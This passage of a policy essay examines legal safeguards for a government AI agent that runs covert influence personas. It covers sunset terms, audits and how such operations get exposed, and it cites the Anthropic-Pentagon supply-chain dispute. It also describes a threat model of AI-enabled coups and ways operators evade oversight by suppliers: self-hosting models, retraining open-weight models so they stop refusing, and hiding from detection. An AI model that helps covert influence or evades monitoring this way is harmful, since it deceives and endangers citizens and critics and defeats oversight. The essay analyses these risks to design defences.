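The center's eight-year term was far too long for software. When Congress set it in 2016, an office needed people to write convincing posts, and by 2024 a cheap language model could do it. But a very short term would end before the legislature had the evidence to decide on renewal. If the agent runs for twelve months, the auditors need four more, the ministry gets one to correct errors and the legislature takes three to debate, the first informed vote comes after 20 months. Two years is therefore about the shortest useful term for the legal power. To keep up with the technology between renewals, the law can permit only a named model and set of functions, so that the ministry needs new approval from the independent body before it installs a more capable model.

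The timing of a sunset clause around elections affects the renewal decision. In November 2026 Senator Mike Rounds proposed to renew section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took over. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a quick renewal, because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the new members decide (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, opposed renewing it before then without major reforms. A clause that expires about six months after an election would give the decision to members whom voters have just chosen and leave them time to read the audit. A deadline shortly before an election is worse, since few members want to look weak on foreign interference during a campaign, and the government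 would have a newly authorised agent for the final weeks.

The law should allow renewal only after the auditors publish their report. A ministry that withholds its log from the auditors would then lose its agent. To keep opponents from shutting down the agent by denying the auditors staff, the legislature could permit one 60-day extension, for detection only. It should also guarantee a vote on amendments, which the reformers of section 702 did not get.

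Requiring a supermajority for renewal is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A two-thirds threshold would usually force a government to win over some of the opposition, whose supporters are the most likely targets, but it would also let a minority shut down a sound programme. It does not ensure scrutiny either. The 45-day extension of section 702 won 70% of the votes cast in the House and contained no reforms.

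When the term ends, permission for campaigns already under way should end too. Ending technical access is the easiest part to automate. The independent body can give the publishing gate a certificate, a small signed file with an end date, and the law can forbid the body from signing one that outlasts the statute. After that date the gate publishes nothing, and officials can't delay the shutdown because it doesn't need their order. The gate needs to get the time from an outside source, because an administrator could otherwise set its clock back. The independent body should also change the passwords of the official accounts, in case somebody has kept a copy of the agent that runs without the gate.

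If the law allowed any personas abroad, the ministry should close them and publish their names, so that no contractor can reuse them.

Data is harder to handle, because profiles of critics endanger them but are also evidence of what the agent did. Before the center closed, Paul (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the department to preserve all its records for an investigation. The request was reasonable, but it left the files with whichever administration came next. The senators who wrote to Rubio in 2025 feared that officials would release selected documents and expose employees' personal information. With an AI agent, the ministry and its contractors could give the audit office one sealed copy of the profiles and of any model trained on them, then delete their own copies. The audit office could then publish the relevant records in full,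 without private names, and destroy the profiles after a set number of years.

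## Exposure by targets, journalists, platforms, staff and AI suppliers

Legislators and voters can't judge a programme they know nothing about, and before Edward Snowden's disclosures few Americans could object when Congress renewed the phone-records law. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for a legislature to learn what agencies do, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On a police patrol, legislators or their auditors inspect a sample of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. With fire alarms, the legislature gives citizens, companies and pressure groups ways to examine and challenge an agency's decisions, and steps in when they object.

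McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, where people complain about violations, to routine inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on work that turns out to be fine, and their samples miss violations that voters care about. Complaints come from people with a grievance, who will thank the member who fixes it. The preference has limits, since Congress still inspects a great deal even when no one has complained.

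The argument depends on people knowing who harmed them. A company knows which regulator refused its licence, but the father who opposed the radar station and lost an argument with forty strangers does not know that a ministry wrote their posts. Alarms can protect him only if someone else can identify who wrote the posts.

### How the known cases came to light

| Case | Who exposed it | What officials then did |
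|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | Burglars, who sent FBI files to newspapers | A Senate inquiry documented the operations |
| South Korean election posts | The opposition, after a tip from a former intelligence officer | Courts convicted the spy chief |
| Israeli army's fake citizens | Haaretz | The army admitted it |
| Pentagon-linked accounts, 2022 | Twitter, Meta and outside researchers | The Pentagon reviewed its operations |
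| Anti-vaccine personas | Facebook in private, then Reuters in public | The Pentagon admitted "missteps" |
| Iran Disinformation Project | A journalist it had attacked | The State Department cut its funding |
| Integrity Initiative | Hackers, then a newspaper that read its tweets | A regulator criticised the trustees |
| Smears of USA Today staff | The two targets and their paper | The Army suspended the contractor's co-owner |
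| British files on critics | A campaign group, through records requests | The government defended the unit |
| EPA's Thunderclap message | The New York Times | GAO found a violation |
| Drug policy office videos | A House subcommittee | GAO found a violation |
| Contractors steering grantees on Iran | The State Department's inspector general | The center checked its other awards |

Official overseers discovered the abuse in two of the twelve cases. That count exaggerates how much more often outsiders find abuse, because an inspector who finds it in a secret programme usually has to report it in secret, and nobody outside knows how many such reports exist.

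Outsiders and auditors both examined the State Department's work on Iran. Mortazavi traced the tweets that the auditors did not assess, while the inspector general discovered the contractor's requests to other grantees, which an outsider could not have learned about from Twitter. Outsiders are good at noticing what a programme publishes, but auditors are better placed to learn who ordered it.

The outsiders also rarely proved the whole case. The Media burglars had files from one FBI office, and it took a Senate committee with access to headquarters to establish the scale of the programme. After Haaretz's story, no body with similar powers published an account of what the Israeli unit had done.

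Exposure usually came faster when the account had a traceable name. The State Department suspended @IranDisinfo's funding about eight months after the award, while the public learned of the anti-vaccine personas four years after they started. The smears of USA Today staff were exposed quickly even though the culprit hid, because the targets worked for a national newspaper and started asking questions at once.

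### Targets and their files

The targets who raised the alarm in these cases were journalists, who had the skills and contacts to investigate. Sepehrifar, an experienced researcher, took the attack on her for ordinary trolling. A villager would be even less likely to suspect a ministry, so a system that depends on targets to expose abuse will protect prominent critics best.

People can sometimes request the files a government holds on them without proving that it targeted them. British data protection law lets people ask a department what personal data it holds on them, and Big Brother Watch learned about the Counter Disinformation Unit partly through such requests. The US Privacy Act of 1974 gives citizens and permanent residents access to many records filed under their names. It also restricts the records federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But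 both laws let agencies withhold material on national security grounds, and a covert agent's files would probably qualify.

If the audit office searches the agent log for a complainant's account and finds nothing, it should say only that it found no record. If a second, unlogged agent had targeted the complainant, a letter clearing the ministry would be misleading and might end a justified investigation.

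### Platforms

Social media companies can see login addresses, devices and payments, which targets and journalists can't. Meta has enforced its rules against deceptive networks on accounts tied to its own government. In November 2022 it reported that a network it had removed that summer had links to individuals associated with the US military.

Companies have been less open at other times. In 2020, Facebook told the Pentagon about the military's anti-vaccine accounts but did not tell the public. The Intercept reported in December 2022 that Twitter had given special privileges to a group of Arabic-language accounts in 2017 at the request of US Central Command. Some of the accounts later hid their military connection, and Twitter left them up for years. A private warning might stop a campaign sooner than a public fight, but the Pentagon ignored Facebook's. Platforms also have reason to avoid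 embarrassing a government that regulates them and may be a customer. Lawmakers could limit that discretion by requiring platforms to publicly disclose every state-run network they remove, whichever state ran it, within, say, 90 days of removal.

Outside researchers can check a platform's work only if they have data. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many journalists used to track how posts spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023, a year after the company, then called Twitter, supplied the data for the study of the Pentagon-linked accounts.

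Since October 2025, European law has let vetted researchers request a large platform's internal data to study risks to elections and civic debate. Congress has passed no equivalent law. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on each request. For most of the big American companies that country is Ireland, so a French minister couldn't veto a study of French government personas on their platforms. Part of the European Union's fine against X was for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

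An agent that runs a few hundred accounts, each with its own history and writing style, would be harder to find than the crudely automated personas of 2022. Platforms would have to rely more on payment records and shared infrastructure, which a government can disguise better than most operators can.

### Journalists

The word "COINTELPRO" appeared on one of the documents from the Media burglary. Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC News, asked the government what it meant and sued under the Freedom of Information Act when officials refused to tell him. The papers he obtained in late 1973 included Hoover's orders starting and ending the programme against the New Left. The Act would have been little use to him without the name from the burglary.

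An agent creates many more documents than an FBI field office did, but reporters would still need human sources because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records. Reuters relied on current and former officials and contractors for its account of the anti-vaccine campaign. Such sources now take a greater risk because in April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from obtaining reporters' records in leak investigations.

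### Whistleblowers in classified programmes

American law protects staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels, but the rules depend on who employs them. Members of the armed forces may go to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and the law forbids reprisals. Another statute protects most employees of defence contractors. The main law for civil servants does not cover intelligence officers. A 1998 act lets them take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

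In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it weeks later, but only because the inspector general had told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

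The 1998 act also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A technician who notices a campaigner on a target list may not know whether this breaks the law or is a policy they dislike. A mandate that made any reply to an unlisted account unlawful would settle the question and make reporting safer and easier.

Retaliation is hard for intelligence employees to fight. They generally have to appeal within the executive branch, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have mostly refused to review the merits of a decision to remove a security clearance, which an intelligence officer needs to keep the job. The law also does not protect someone who gives classified documents to a journalist, because courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence under the Espionage Act. Snowden, whose revelations changed the law, went to Russia.

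### When agents replace the staff

An order in a large organisation has always passed through people who could question it, delay it or tell a reporter. If agents do the work, a leader needs fewer people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They fear that a small group could use AI to seize a state without the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. Harassing critics is a much smaller undertaking than a coup, so a government could do it with far less capable agents.

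The arithmetic used for audit samples also gives a rough sense of how much staff numbers could affect the chance of a leak. If each of 200 people has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. With eight people, it is about 4%. For the chance to return to 63%, each of the eight would have to be roughly 24 times as likely to leak, at about 12% a year.

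A large staff makes exposure much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because real people are not independent in this way. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, and often a belief that the work is justified. The FBI ran COINTELPRO for 15 years with many agents, and burglars rather than agents exposed it to the public. In South Korea, an insider's tip helped expose the operation, but many other employees had followed orders they knew or suspected were illegal. Senior American diplomats objected to the anti-vaccine campaign but did not stop it.

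Agents still need people to run them. Engineers connect the accounts and repair the system, officials approve campaigns, and contractors send invoices. These people may know more than earlier propagandists did. A soldier who wrote posts in Tampa saw only part of the operation, but an engineer with access to the log could see every target and instruction. A million short messages would fit on a memory stick. Snowden had similar access as a systems administrator, and he exposed programmes that thousands of others had kept secret.

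But a government that needs only eight people can choose them for loyalty and watch them closely, which would be much harder with 200. It may also replace some of the engineers with coding agents. So the reply is strongest where the law dictates who must be involved. If a campaign needs approval from an official outside the minister's circle, and a body with its own staff receives a copy of the log, at least some of the people who know about the campaign will be independent of the minister.

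Agents could also refuse. A developer can train a model to decline orders to attack or impersonate citizens, though a model can't reliably determine from a short instruction whether its target is a citizen. Refusal would at least slow down a ministry that had no other model to use.

### What AI suppliers can see

When a government rents a model over the internet, the supplier may be able to read its prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), on Russian and Iranian campaigns, shows how revealing those prompts can be. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Platforms and targets would not normally see such reports, and a ministry running personas would produce similar ones. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat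 Report* (2026) describes an earlier Chinese-linked case in which internal work reports covered how the operators tried to avoid detection.

The supplier still saw only part of each operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and that much of what it published was genuine research by local employees who seem not to have known whom they worked for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI published its findings, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

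OpenAI also had little to lose from these exposures, because it doesn't offer its models in Russia and the operators had to disguise their location to use them. To expose its own government, the company would have to read a customer's confidential work and publish it, risking the contract and perhaps breaking secrecy law.

OpenAI's stated rules would cover a government's personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them, and makes no exception for democracies or for replies to others' propaganda. The company's usage policies of October 2025 also banned impersonation and both foreign and domestic election interference, and required its approval for national security uses. That approval is a real check, but the public may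 never learn what the company approved. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced exceptions to its usage policy for some government customers but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns and censorship.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic later insisted on its terms in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. By early 2026 it had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

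On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

The courts have so far disagreed about the government's conduct towards Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and barred it from enforcing a set of measures against the company (CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view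 that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk of the kind the law covers. Defence contractors also may not use Claude on Pentagon work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

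A supplier's terms protect critics only against uses that the supplier thought to exclude and was willing to contest. Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions mentions influence operations. The company could have called it mass surveillance if the Pentagon had used Claude to profile thousands of American critics, but neither prohibition would clearly have applied if the Pentagon had used Claude to write a persona's reply to one nurse in San Diego.

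Relying on suppliers at all also raises a democratic objection, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a military has good reason not to depend on a company that might withdraw its consent during a war. This is a fair argument for letting the Pentagon buy elsewhere, but a weaker one for penalising the company, since other suppliers will notice the penalty and may stop asking how officials use their models. A legislature could answer most of the objection by writing the ban on covert domestic messaging into law and protecting suppliers that refuse to break it or that report suspected breaches to an independent body.

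### Models that no supplier watches

Governments often run a supplier's model on computers that the supplier can't monitor. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT in January 2025 that American agencies could host in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic announced models for classified networks that June. This is sensible security, because a spy inside the supplier could otherwise learn which foreign networks an agency was investigating, but it also means that only the customer can check whether it is following the supplier's terms. Anthropic said that its classified models refuse less often when working with classified material, so the training that might make a model decline an order can also change for government users.

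Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which leaves no supplier to read the operator's prompts or close its account. The operator can also retrain the model if it refuses a request. IntelEye built its fake Israelis on an open-weight model. The best hosted models are more capable, but Olejnik's small local models could already keep up a political argument in character, and a ministry needs little more than that to trouble a campaigner.

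Purchasing law could narrow the gap. It could require an agency to register every model it uses for public messaging, including downloaded ones, and to run them only on systems that send a copy of the log to the independent body. Using an unregistered model would then be an offence in itself, and an engineer who found one could report that specific offence.
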